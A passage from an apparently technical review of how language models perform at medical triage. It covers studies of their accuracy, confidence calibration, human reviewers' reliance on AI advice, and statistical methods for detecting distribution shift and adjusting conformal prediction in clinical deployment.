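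Whether these answers should count as errors depends on what the patient does next. Someone who checks the readings and follows the plan would get to hospital in time, but someone who remembers only "get seen today" might wait for an appointment. A physician who audited a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient needed emergency care. But this was one physician's view of a small sample chosen to include difficult answers, whereas three physicians had agreed closely on the original labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues justify the asthma label by the raised carbon dioxide, reduced peak flow and low oxygen, none of which appears in the symptom-only version. The label is therefore well supported in the version that includes these measurements, which ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 13 of 16 variants.

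Scoring rules also determine whether confidence looks calibrated. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model stated 80% confidence in every answer to the four emergency vignettes. At the six models' accuracy, that figure would be about right with the original prompt (83% correct) and with one-letter answers to prompts in the patient's wording (79%), but 30 points too high with free-text answers (50%). Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not analyse confidence. They also caution that, because each format produced fresh answers, their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

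A staged system that acts on a single triage level has the same problem as the judges. It has to reduce conditional advice, such as "go if your ketones are high", to one action, and a confidence score for the resulting level does not show that the advice was conditional. Sending the condition to the nurse with the message would at least preserve it.

### Urgency inside open models

In a follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of processing at which format takes effect. They ran the 60 vignettes through three open models and trained probes to tell from each model's internal activity whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. The AUROC in this table measures how well a probe separates emergencies from other cases, not right answers from wrong ones. "Answer token" here means the last position before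 the model begins its answer.

| Model | AUROC over the case text | At the answer token, letter | At the answer token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Urgency was easy to read while the models processed the case, but harder when they chose an answer. The difference was statistically significant for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, but not for Gemma 3 4B.

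Confidence scores based on token probability come from the point where the model chooses an answer letter. If little information about urgency remains there, a letter's probability may depend more on the layout of the options than on the patient's condition. Two further results fit this idea. In both Gemma models, the features that responded most strongly to the answer instructions made up more than 91% of the direct contribution to the letters' scores, while the identified medical features contributed nothing. Shuffling which letter stood for which urgency level also raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 55.0% to 69.8%. A hospital that runs an open model might therefore get a better warning of triage errors from a probe on the case text than from the letter's probability.

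Nobody has tested that, and there are reasons for caution. The signal faded about as much before free-text answers as before letter answers, so fading alone can't explain the differences between formats. Qwen3-8B still chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases, compared with 63% for always choosing "24 to 48 hours", which suggests that some information survived in a form the probe could not detect. The probes' accuracy may also be overstated, because the researchers held out one vignette at a time, leaving the other version of the same scenario, with the same correct level, in the training data. When they altered the features associated with the answer format in Gemma 3 4B, at most two of its 60 answers changed, so those features may not drive its choices.

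A result from Gemma 3 4B comes closer to testing confidence. Probes on the final position before a letter answer predicted, with an AUROC of about 0.77, whether switching to free text would change a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. That position seems to hold some information about how fragile an answer is, at least in this small model.

### Atypical cases and repeated answers

More recent models did well on emergencies in a test that included misleading cues. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 vignettes, written in Chinese, about ten urological conditions. Half described patients who needed emergency care. Some contained reassuring wording, patients who played down their symptoms, or relatives who suggested a wrong explanation. On 15 August 2026, the researchers gave each vignette three times to GPT-5.6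 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi 3.0, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX and Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant. They imposed no answer format, and two urologists sorted the 900 replies into emergency care, a routine visit or observation at home.

The systems chose the right triage level in 89.1% of replies and missed only 6 of 450 emergencies. Claude Opus 4.8 missed five of these and Kimi 3.0 missed one. The systems had more trouble telling routine visits from home care. Cai and colleagues do not report results separately for the vignettes with misleading cues, so it is unclear whether those cues caused errors.

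Conditional advice is unsafe when its conditions for seeking emergency care are too strict, as in one of the missed emergencies. A 58-year-old with diabetes described numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus, with a slight fever. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that needs surgery. Claude Opus 4.8 attributed the numbness partly to diabetes and recommended an ordinary clinic visit "today or tomorrow", with emergency care only if the temperature passed 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or the pain became substantial. This advice had the same form as the ketoacidosis advice, but both urologists judged that it could delay treatment, because the patient needed emergency assessment even without severe pain or a high fever.

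A correct urgency level did not guarantee safe advice either. Kimi 3.0 and DeepSeek V4 told a patient with a painful, constricted foreskin to go to the emergency department, but also gave detailed instructions for an unsupervised procedure that the urologists considered dangerous. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score for the urgency level would not have reflected the risk from those instructions.

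Cai and colleagues recommend sending low-confidence answers to a human reviewer, but they measured no confidence scores. Agreement between their repeated runs provides indirect evidence. Ant Afu gave the same level in all three runs for 48 of the 50 vignettes, the highest agreement of the six systems, yet 17 of its 150 replies were wrong. The two vignettes with inconsistent answers account for at most six of those errors. The remaining errors come in threes, because each is on a vignette that got the same wrong level in every run, so there are at least 12 of them. A rule that deferred only when the runs disagreed would have accepted them all.

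Consistency is also a poor way to compare systems. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, November 2026) introduces SAFE-Triage, a framework for evaluating triage tools. It combines human ratings, automated measures, grading by a language model and simulated cases, but it does not measure confidence. The paper applies the framework to two tools, one in which GPT-5.2 handled the whole task and another in which a statistical model set the urgency level from yes-or-no questions and a language model wrote the text.

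The statistical tool gave each of 40 vignettes the same triage level in all 20 runs, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common level in 85% of runs. But in a separate test on hospital records, GPT-5.2 was more accurate (57.5% against 42.8%) and under-triaged fewer patients. The statistical tool was consistent because it applies a fixed formula, so an agreement score could not have shown which of its answers to defer.

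The good results on textbook emergencies did not fully hold in the framework's simulated cases, where GPT-5.2's most common urgency level was too low in three of 12 cases of stroke, heart attack and blood clots in the lung. These errors are not equivalent to ChatGPT Health's 24-to-48-hour advice, because the cases used the five-level Emergency Severity Index, on which a patient rated one level too low can still be in the emergency department. In five cases of a rare blood-clotting disorder, GPT-5.2 ranked the disease first in only 6 of 100 outputs, but its most common urgency level was right in three of the five. It could rate a patient as seriously ill without identifying the disease, so a low confidence score for the diagnosis would not necessarily mean that the urgency level was wrong.

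## Hospital records, clinical reviewers and services in use

Vignettes are tidy cases whose urgency level physicians agreed on beforehand. Hospital records are less complete, and the level counted as correct is often the one the staff on duty chose. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with physicians on 39,375 visits to the emergency department of a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The physicians had rated each patient on the five-level Emergency Severity Index. The researchers turned the records into English summaries with the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and gave every model the same prompt.

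In the table, weighted kappa measures agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce). The shift is the average number of levels by which the model's ratings differed from the physicians' ratings. A negative shift means the model rated patients as more urgent, on average, than the physicians did.

| Model | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Average shift |
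|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.467 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.304 | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 34.2% | 0.261 | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 | −0.15 |

Every model over-triaged on average, but over-triage and under-triage errors cancel out in that figure. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average shift and the worst agreement, so it must have under-triaged many patients and over-triaged many others.

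The direction of a model's errors also depended on what it was predicting, so a clinic can't assume that a model which over-triages on one scale will be cautious on another. GPT-5 Thinking rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, but it missed more hospital admissions than it wrongly predicted. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted. Qwen identified about 79% of them, but also predicted admission for about 43% of the patients who did not need it.

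The models were better at recognising which part of the body was affected than at judging how ill the patient was. They also had to choose one of 15 destinations for each patient. Nedos and colleagues scored these choices with F1, which falls when a model misses patients who belong in a category or includes patients who don't. Claude Sonnet 4, the best at this task, scored 0.87 for ophthalmology and 0.85 for paediatrics, but only 0.19 for the shock room and 0.24 for the fast track, the two destinations that depend on severity. Missing vital signs may explain part of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.02 for orthopaedics, but the hospital has no orthopaedics department and sees few such cases.

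The researchers did not prompt the models for a confidence score, so the study can't show whether the models' confidence was lower when they were wrong. The researchers also excluded replies in an invalid format, which ranged from 2.1% of cases for GPT-5 Thinking to 9.6% for DeepSeek. A live system would have to pass those cases to a person. Counting them as disagreements would lower DeepSeek's exact agreement from 59.4% to 53.7%.

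### Stated confidence on real visits

Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, recorded the models' stated confidence. They used all 16,107 visits by adults who walked into a German emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. Measured against the nurses' urgency levels, the models' expected calibration error ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, and most models were overconfident. On the examination questions that Boie and colleagues used, it ranged from 0.060 to 0.127. The two studies tested different sets of models, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the expectation that calibration is worse on real patients than on examinations.

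Some of the models' apparent overconfidence may come from the nurses' mistakes. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, which tests models on American and Korean triage records, warns that nurses' initial assessments are prone to error. In the Californian study described earlier, nurses mis-triaged about a third of visits. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the low scores of the weakest models, whose weighted kappa was as low as 0.18.

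The best result, a kappa of 0.75, came from a prompt that led the model through the triage algorithm step by step. Benning and colleagues conclude that such prompting seems to matter more than the model's size or design. They also found that repeated runs gave substantially different outputs in 23% of cases. Disagreement between runs could be a reason to defer, but an ECE based on stated confidence does not show whether those were the cases the models got wrong.

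### Confidence scores fitted on memorised cases

A model's confidence scores can look excellent because the model was given the answers beforehand. Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, built three triage models from seven months of records at Lille University Hospital. The one they ranked highest, URGENTIAPARSE, combines FlauBERT, a small French language model, with a classifier that gives each urgency level a probability. It assigned the same level as a panel of senior physicians for 90.0% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the triage nurses.

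The 90% accuracy appears to include the patients used to train the model. The researchers trained it on 526 patients and held back 131. Its accuracy was 100% on the training patients and about 50% on the others, which averages to about 90% across all 657. The paper also reports the model's sensitivity for the two most urgent levels using all 90 patients at those levels, only about 19 of whom were held back.

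On new patients, URGENTIAPARSE was no more accurate than always guessing the most common triage level, which was correct for 54% of patients. Its probabilities had a log loss of about 1.5, where log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, $p$ is the probability given to the correct level, and lower is better. Giving every patient the same probabilities, equal to the overall share of each level, would have produced a log loss of about 1.2.

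Suppose a developer used the 526 training patients as the calibration set for this model. The model gives the right level a probability close to 1 every time, so its calibration looks perfect. Temperature scaling would push every score still closer to 1, because with no errors in the data, the likelihood keeps rising as the temperature falls towards zero. If new patients also receive scores near 1 and half of those answers are wrong, the ECE is about 0.5. A threshold of 0.95 would accept nearly every answer, with a selective risk of about 50%. The developer could not have detected this problem from the training patients, because the model makes no errors on them.

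The ranking of the three models reverses on the held-back patients. TRIAGEMASTER, which Lansiaux and colleagues ranked last, was correct for about 72% of them, and EMERGINET for about 60%. These figures need caution too, because the paper also gives TRIAGEMASTER's overall agreement as 55.4%, which does not fit its accuracy on either group.

Lansiaux and colleagues acknowledge the severe overfitting and say that the model is not ready for clinical use. Their sample was also unusual, covering only the 657 of 73,236 visits that a group of fewer than ten volunteer nurses had recorded. Only four patients were at the most urgent level, too few to check the model's calibration for that group.

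A model can also look up past cases instead of training on them. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 access to Hong Kong's triage guidelines and records of 3,000 visits to one hospital. On 236 other visits to that hospital, the model's accuracy, measured against experienced nurses' ratings, rose from 54.2% to 80.2%. When the five triage levels were grouped into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, over-triage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%.

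The published figures imply that the plain model rated four urgent patients as non-urgent, while the retrieval system rated three of the 46 patients who needed immediate care as only urgent. The retrieval system therefore made one fewer under-triage error, but its errors were more serious. These numbers are too small to show a real difference. Judged by patient outcomes, the retrieval system did slightly better than the nurses on duty. It put 124 of the 130 patients with serious outcomes in the top three categories, and the nurses put 117 there.

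The system also labels its confidence in each answer as high, medium or low, which could help staff decide which answers to double-check. But Wong and Wong took the test visits and the past cases from one hospital. For a complaint that is rare there, the system would have few similar cases to retrieve and would depend mostly on the guidelines.

### Stigmatizing details in patient records

Two patients with the same illness can have very different records, depending on who wrote them. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment on this by Jarrett and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Using records from two American emergency departments, the researchers paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and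 should be seen first. With neutral records, all three chose the higher-risk patient much more often than chance.

Next, the researchers added 18 kinds of detail to the records and ran 221,556 comparisons, as reported in Alexander (2026), *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor reversed a correct choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

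Stigmatizing wording did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the wordings sometimes differed in more than tone. One pair contrasted a patient on maintenance therapy for opioid use disorder with one who had injected heroin that day, which are different medical situations. Still, the comparison used patients' later outcomes, so a model that moved such a patient down the queue made an error whatever the reason.

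Differences in how staff word their records can shift a staged system's inputs, and sorting cases by complaint would not reveal this shift. A hospital might choose its confidence threshold on neutral records and then receive patients from a clinic whose staff routinely note frequent visits. Ideally, the model's confidence would be low whenever one added detail could reverse its choice, and the system would defer the case. The experiment measured which patient the models put first, so it does not show whether a threshold would have caught the reversals.

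### How often reviewers correct a wrong answer

Deferral helps only if the reviewer can overrule the model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, a system whose answers came from Llama-4 Scout. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, then gave a final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

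The gain came from questions that CORA answered correctly. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians' first answers had been right in 48 of those 92 (52%), well below their overall accuracy, so they and CORA tended to get the same questions wrong. After seeing CORA's answer, the physicians were right in only 31. A hospital that expected them to correct 70.8% of CORA's errors would have expected about 65 right answers.

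In a study by Chanda and colleagues, supporting citations had an effect much like that of a high confidence score. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions for which most raters found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. But when CORA was wrong and physicians had first answered correctly, they kept their answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they judged that a source supported CORA, compared with 23 of the 25 where they found no support. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so unusually plausible errors could have produced both the apparent support and the changes of mind. The researchers did not test numerical confidence, but a score that is usually reliable could mislead reviewers in the same way.

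Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

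Reviewers can also err by rejecting correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists adopted correct advice in only 10.0% of cases where their own answer was wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 85.6% of cases where the advice was wrong. Such reviewers would catch many of a model's errors but gain little from seeing its answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found reports of both over-reliance and under-reliance, and of clinicians whose trust fell sharply after they saw the system make mistakes.

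*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that language models' lists of possible diagnoses made less-experienced physicians more accurate but did not improve specialists' diagnoses. Biased responses from the models greatly reduced the benefit. The physicians who gain most from a model's suggestions on an unfamiliar case may therefore be the least able to tell when the suggestions are wrong.

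A clinic cannot assume that reviewers will learn a model's weaknesses by working with it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The participants did not know whether the AI was validated or experimental, and the paper suggests that they probably assumed it was validated. A clinic could correct that assumption by telling reviewers which kinds of cases the system was tested on.

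### Whether displayed uncertainty makes reviewers more careful

Showing reviewers the model's confidence may reduce over-reliance when scores are low, but high scores can discourage them from checking closely enough to catch a confident error. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, which proposes a scoring framework for AI diagnoses, reports an override rate of only 1.7% for predictions with 90–99% confidence and treats this as a success.

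The override rate can't be judged a success without knowing how many of those predictions were wrong. If confidence in that band were perfectly calibrated, about 5% of them would be wrong, and clinicians would catch at most about a third of the errors, even if every override corrected one. On unfamiliar cases where 20% of such predictions were wrong, clinicians overriding at the same rate would catch at most 8.5% of the errors.

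*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested several ways of displaying uncertainty. In the study, 192 people saw eight difficult medical questions and GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw it as a single number for the whole answer, a number for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Participants could search the web or follow links before giving their own answer.

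None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. A single number, the closest match to a confidence score in a staged system, made people less confident in their own answers but did not make them agree with the model more often. Shading on words increased agreement with the model. Numbers for each step led people to check other sources less, so the extra detail seems to have replaced checking.

These results leave open whether a good score would help. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers by how good their uncertainty figures were, and they note that current models are still often overconfident when wrong. Wording may also matter. In earlier work they cite, beginning an answer with "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

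Clinicians' own confidence is not a reliable safeguard either. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They were somewhat more confident with the system switched on, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance, and their confidence did not track the system's accuracy. Explaining the AI's advice does not always prevent such errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

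A clinic could reduce this influence by having the nurse assign an urgency level before seeing the model's. What the clinic displays affects only the cases that reach a reviewer.

### How services stage their oversight

A service can also set the amount of human review without using a confidence score. For example, a clinic might introduce a model that assigns urgency levels. For the first 100 patients, a nurse approves every level before it is used. The nurse then reviews levels after use until the 500th patient, and checks a weekly sample from then on.

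This schedule reduces review as the clinic sees more patients, regardless of the model's confidence. As in the period of full deferral described earlier, nurses judge even the early answers about which the model was most confident. However, the first patients may not resemble later ones. If a certain kind of patient makes up 1 in 200 and patients arrive at random, there is a 61% chance that none is among the first 100 and an 8% chance that none is among the first 500. If the clinic later takes on a new group of patients, they would get the least review unless the clinic restarts the schedule for them.

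A service can also use AI only for advice and have a person make every decision. Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of an AI tool that advises triage nurses. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. This is better evidence of practical benefit than a test on old records. But the evaluation tested the nurses and the tool together, so it can't show how safe the tool would be if a hospital accepted its confident answers without a nurse checking them.

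Hospitals that want to take that step often lack the figures they need. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage published up to the end of 2025. In four studies of adult emergency patients, the pooled AUROC for identifying those who would deteriorate or need critical care was 0.874. This measures how well the tools ranked patients by risk, not how well they flagged their own mistakes.

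The review found that the prediction studies' main weaknesses included incomplete reporting of calibration and a lack of external validation. Testing a tool at another hospital is the most direct way to learn whether its threshold still works when the patients, the staff's wording and the prevalence of emergencies all change. Ashour and El-Banna call for such tests at several hospitals, and for checking calibration separately in different patient groups, before hospitals adopt these tools routinely.

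## Detecting unfamiliar questions without knowing the right answers

To test a triage tool at a new site, a clinic has to know what happened to its patients, which it may not learn for weeks, if ever. But the messages, the model's answers and the confidence scores are available immediately. In the illustrative clinic that took over a maternity practice, 200 of the 1,000 daily messages were unfamiliar and the number of errors doubled. Staff could have noticed part of this change on the first day by comparing the new messages with the calibration set.

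### Comparing new questions with old ones

An *embedding model* turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one that produces 384 numbers per question. A clinic can embed a new message, find its ten nearest neighbours in the calibration set and average the distances to them. A natural threshold for flagging the message as unfamiliar is the average distance that only 5% of the calibration messages exceed when the clinic compares each with the rest.

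Suppose the clinic sends every flagged message to a nurse, and the alarm flags 60% of the maternity messages and 5% of the familiar ones, regardless of their confidence scores. Of the 120 maternity answers that the first stage would have accepted, 72 now go to nurses, along with 24 of the 480 familiar ones. If the nurses make no mistakes, these 96 extra reviews prevent about 23 of the day's 60 errors.

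Distance can be measured for a single message, even the first of its kind, and embedding a message takes far less computation than answering it. But distance reflects all differences between texts, whether or not they matter medically. "My chest feels tight" probably lies close to "My chest feels tight and I'm 34 weeks pregnant", although the pregnant patient may need different advice.

A clinic can also train a classifier to tell calibration messages from new ones. This requires no right answers, because the clinic knows which batch each message came from. If the classifier gives a message with embedding $z$ a probability $P(\text{new} \mid z)$ of being new, the *density ratio* is

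$$r(z) = \frac{P(\text{new}\mid z)}{P(\text{old}\mid z)} \times \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}},$$

where $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ are the sizes of the batches. It estimates how many times as common such messages are now as they were in the calibration set. If maternity messages made up 2% of the calibration set and make up 20% of the new messages, their density ratio is 10. For all other messages it is 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82.

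The classifier can test whether new messages, taken as a whole, differ from old ones. An AUROC close to 0.5 on messages held back from training means it has found no difference. A value only modestly above 0.5 can still matter. In this example, a classifier that recognised maternity messages perfectly and found no other difference would have an AUROC of only 0.59, because four-fifths of the new messages are of the old kinds.

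The density ratio also flags single messages, but only after the classifier has learned the pattern from enough similar ones. The main effort is collecting a batch of new messages and refitting the classifier as they change. The method needs little computing power. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, and got similar results with three embedding models and three types of classifier. However, a high ratio does not prove that an answer is wrong. On MedXpertQA, the ratios that She and colleagues computed marked the questions as unfamiliar but did not help to rank the answers.

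### Disagreement between models

Disagreement between two models puts a number on their errors without any labels. When they give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the questions, their error rates must satisfy

$$e_1 + e_2 \ge d.$$

If two models disagree on 40% of the maternity messages, at least one model is wrong on 20% or more of the messages. This bound does not hold for borderline cases where two urgency levels are acceptable, since both models can then be right even though they disagree.

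There is no corresponding upper limit, because two models that always agree could both be wrong every time. The shared failures on medical cases described earlier make this a real possibility. To use disagreement to flag individual messages, the clinic would have to pay for a second model on every message, but a random sample is enough to monitor the whole population.

*Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) describes *Calib-n*, which trains an auxiliary model to combine the answers of several language models into one confidence score. Including how much those models agreed improved calibration on four question sets. Like any other fitted score, it depends on a calibration set of answers already marked right or wrong.

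### Changes in the distribution of scores

The cheapest check uses only the confidence scores, which a staged system already has. A standard measure of drift is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_s \left| F_{\text{new}}(s) - F_{\text{old}}(s) \right|,$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. With 710 calibration scores and 1,000 new ones, chance alone produces a $D$ above about 0.067 one time in twenty. This check can flag only a population, since a single score of 0.93 looks the same wherever it came from.

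A change in a small group is easy to miss when all messages are tested together. If the scores of the 200 maternity messages differ from the rest by 0.30, the gap over all 1,000 messages is only 0.06. Pooling a week of messages lowers the alarm level to about 0.053, so the change would probably be detected. Pooling more weeks would hardly help, because with 710 calibration scores the alarm level stays above 0.051. In the original example, the model was as confident about maternity messages as about the rest, so there might be no drift to detect.

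Scores can also drift in a direction that looks reassuring. In the image experiment by Mitra and colleagues, the small network deferred less often as accuracy fell, but a drift test would have detected the shift in scores.

If emergencies and other messages each look the same as before, drift even reveals the new prevalence. Suppose a system flagged 80% of the emergencies and 10% of the other messages in its calibration set. At a prevalence of 5%, it flags 13.5% of all messages. If it now flags 24%, the prevalence $\pi$ must satisfy

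$$0.80\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi) = 0.24,$$

which gives 20%. The clinic can then apply the odds correction for prevalence. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) tests an iterative method of this kind on retinal images, changing the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50% or 90%. It tended to work best when the researchers had first calibrated the model with a separate constant for each class. *LaSCal* (2024) estimates the calibration error itself without new labels, under the same assumption.

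The result depends heavily on this assumption. The system would also flag 24% of messages if prevalence had stayed at 5% and its false-alarm rate had risen from 10% to 21%, perhaps because the new patients describe minor complaints more dramatically. The clinic can't distinguish these cases by the flag rate alone, but it should raise its risk estimates if prevalence rose and lower them if the false-alarm rate rose.

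### What unlabelled questions cannot show

Every detector that works without the right answers uses only the questions, the model's answers and its confidence scores. If two populations have identical questions, the model gives both the same answers with the same confidence, so the detector must give both the same result. But the right answers can differ between the populations, and the model's accuracy and calibration can then differ too. The detector can therefore measure how much the input has changed, but it cannot measure calibration without an assumption about the right answers.

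Messages can be flagged as unfamiliar even when the model answers them as well as before. Suppose the clinic's new messaging app puts the line "Patient message, reply by SMS" above every text. A classifier can use this line to separate old from new messages perfectly, and the embedding distances may rise too. If the line does not affect the model's answers, they remain as accurate as before, but a rule that defers every flagged message would still send up to 1,000 messages a day to nurses who can handle 550.

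Suppose a faulty batch of insulin reaches local pharmacies. Each day, about 20 patients with diabetes write that their blood sugar has been a little high since yesterday, and the model advises them to see a doctor within two days, which was the right advice before the faulty batch. Now half of these patients are in the early stage of ketoacidosis and need emergency care. If the system accepts all 20 answers, it makes 10 more errors a day, and selective risk rises from 5% to 6.7%. The messages have the same wording, length and scores as before, and an increase from 20 to 25 patients would be within normal daily variation.

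Methods that correct confidence estimates without new labels need an assumption to replace the missing answers, and they differ mainly in what that assumption is.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can use density ratios to restore its guarantee when the mix of questions changes, assuming the right answer to a given question has not changed. Lin and colleagues credit the method to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019).

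Take $m$ calibration questions and one new question $x$, all with their right answers, and suppose we do not know which of the $m+1$ is the new one. Under exchangeability, each has a chance of $1/(m+1)$. If the mix has changed, the probability that question $i$ is the new one is proportional to

$$p'(x_i)\prod_{j\ne i} p(x_j),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the old and new distributions of questions. The chances of the right answers given the questions are the same whichever one is new, so they cancel. Dividing by the product of all the $p(x_j)$ leaves $p'(x_i)/p(x_i)$, which is the density ratio $r_i$. The chance that calibration question $i$ is the new one is therefore

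$$w_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j + r_x}.$$

The ordinary method finds its cut-off for $1-p$ (one minus the model's probability for the right answer) by counting questions, whereas the weighted method adds up their weights. The weighted cut-off $q$ is the smallest value for which the calibration questions with $1-p \le q$ have a total weight of at least $1-\alpha$. The new question has the remaining weight, $r_x/(\sum_j r_j + r_x)$, and the method treats its unknown $1-p$ as larger than any cut-off. When every ratio is 1, the two methods give the same cut-off.

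With a small calibration set, a single unusual case can determine the cut-off. Suppose 9 of 99 calibration questions are obstetric, and half of the new ones are. The density ratio is 5.5 for obstetric questions and 0.55 for the rest. For a new obstetric question, the weights in the denominator sum to 104.5, and the question itself accounts for 5.3% of that total. At an error rate of 10%, the calibration questions above the cut-off can hold at most 4.7% of the weight, which is less than the weight of one obstetric question. The cut-off must therefore be at least as high as the highest of the nine obstetric values.

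If only four of the 99 calibration questions are obstetric, the density ratio for obstetric questions is 12.4 and the new question holds 11.1% of the weight. The calibration questions' weights then total less than 90%, so the answer set has to include every urgency level, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't help with triage.

*DS-CP*, the version that Lin and colleagues developed for language models, addresses this by replacing the new question's ratio with the largest ratio in the calibration set. The same cut-off then applies to every new question in a batch. In the example with nine obstetric cases, a very unusual question with a ratio of 50 would hold 34% of the weight under the original method, and the prediction set would list every answer. Under DS-CP it would hold 5.3%, and the prediction set could leave some answers out.

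The guarantee becomes weaker in exchange. Under some independence conditions, Lin and colleagues prove that the chance of including the right answer is at least

$$1 - \alpha - 2\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[w_i\,\mathrm{TV}_i\big],$$

where $w_i$ now uses the DS-CP weights and $\mathrm{TV}_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how differently $1-p$ is distributed for calibration question $i$ and for the new question. This gap is small if the model does about equally well on questions with similar embeddings. A clinic can't compute it without the right answers to the new questions, and it may be largest for exactly those unusual messages on which the original method would have given up.

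A clinic can compute the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2},$$

which shows how far the cut-off depends on a few questions. The 99 calibration questions are worth about 33 when nine are obstetric and about 15 when four are. A collapse in this number is a good reason to stop trusting the weights.

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on a version of MMLU with 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. They used 16 older open models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and early Qwen models, and aimed for answer sets that included the correct answer 90% of the time. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well short of this target on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. DS-CP raised median coverage for every model, with the largest gains on the pairs where the ordinary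 method had done worst. However, its answer sets were somewhat larger, and coverage was still below the target on some pairs.

The weights fail if the right answers have changed, as with the faulty insulin, or if the calibration set has nothing resembling the new questions. They also fail if the embedding omits details that affect the model's accuracy. For example, if it places pregnant and non-pregnant patients with chest pain at nearly the same point, both get the same ratio, even if the model performs very differently on them.

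### Keeping the ranking and moving the scores

*RAPCal*, which Hu and colleagues presented in 2026, relies on a different assumption, that harder questions lower a model's accuracy but leave its ranking of answers intact. According to She and colleagues, the method starts from the observation that rankings are more stable under distribution shift than confidence values. It creates provisional labels consistent with the ranking and uses them to calibrate the model on the new questions.

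The simplest rank-preserving correction adds one constant to the log-odds of every score,

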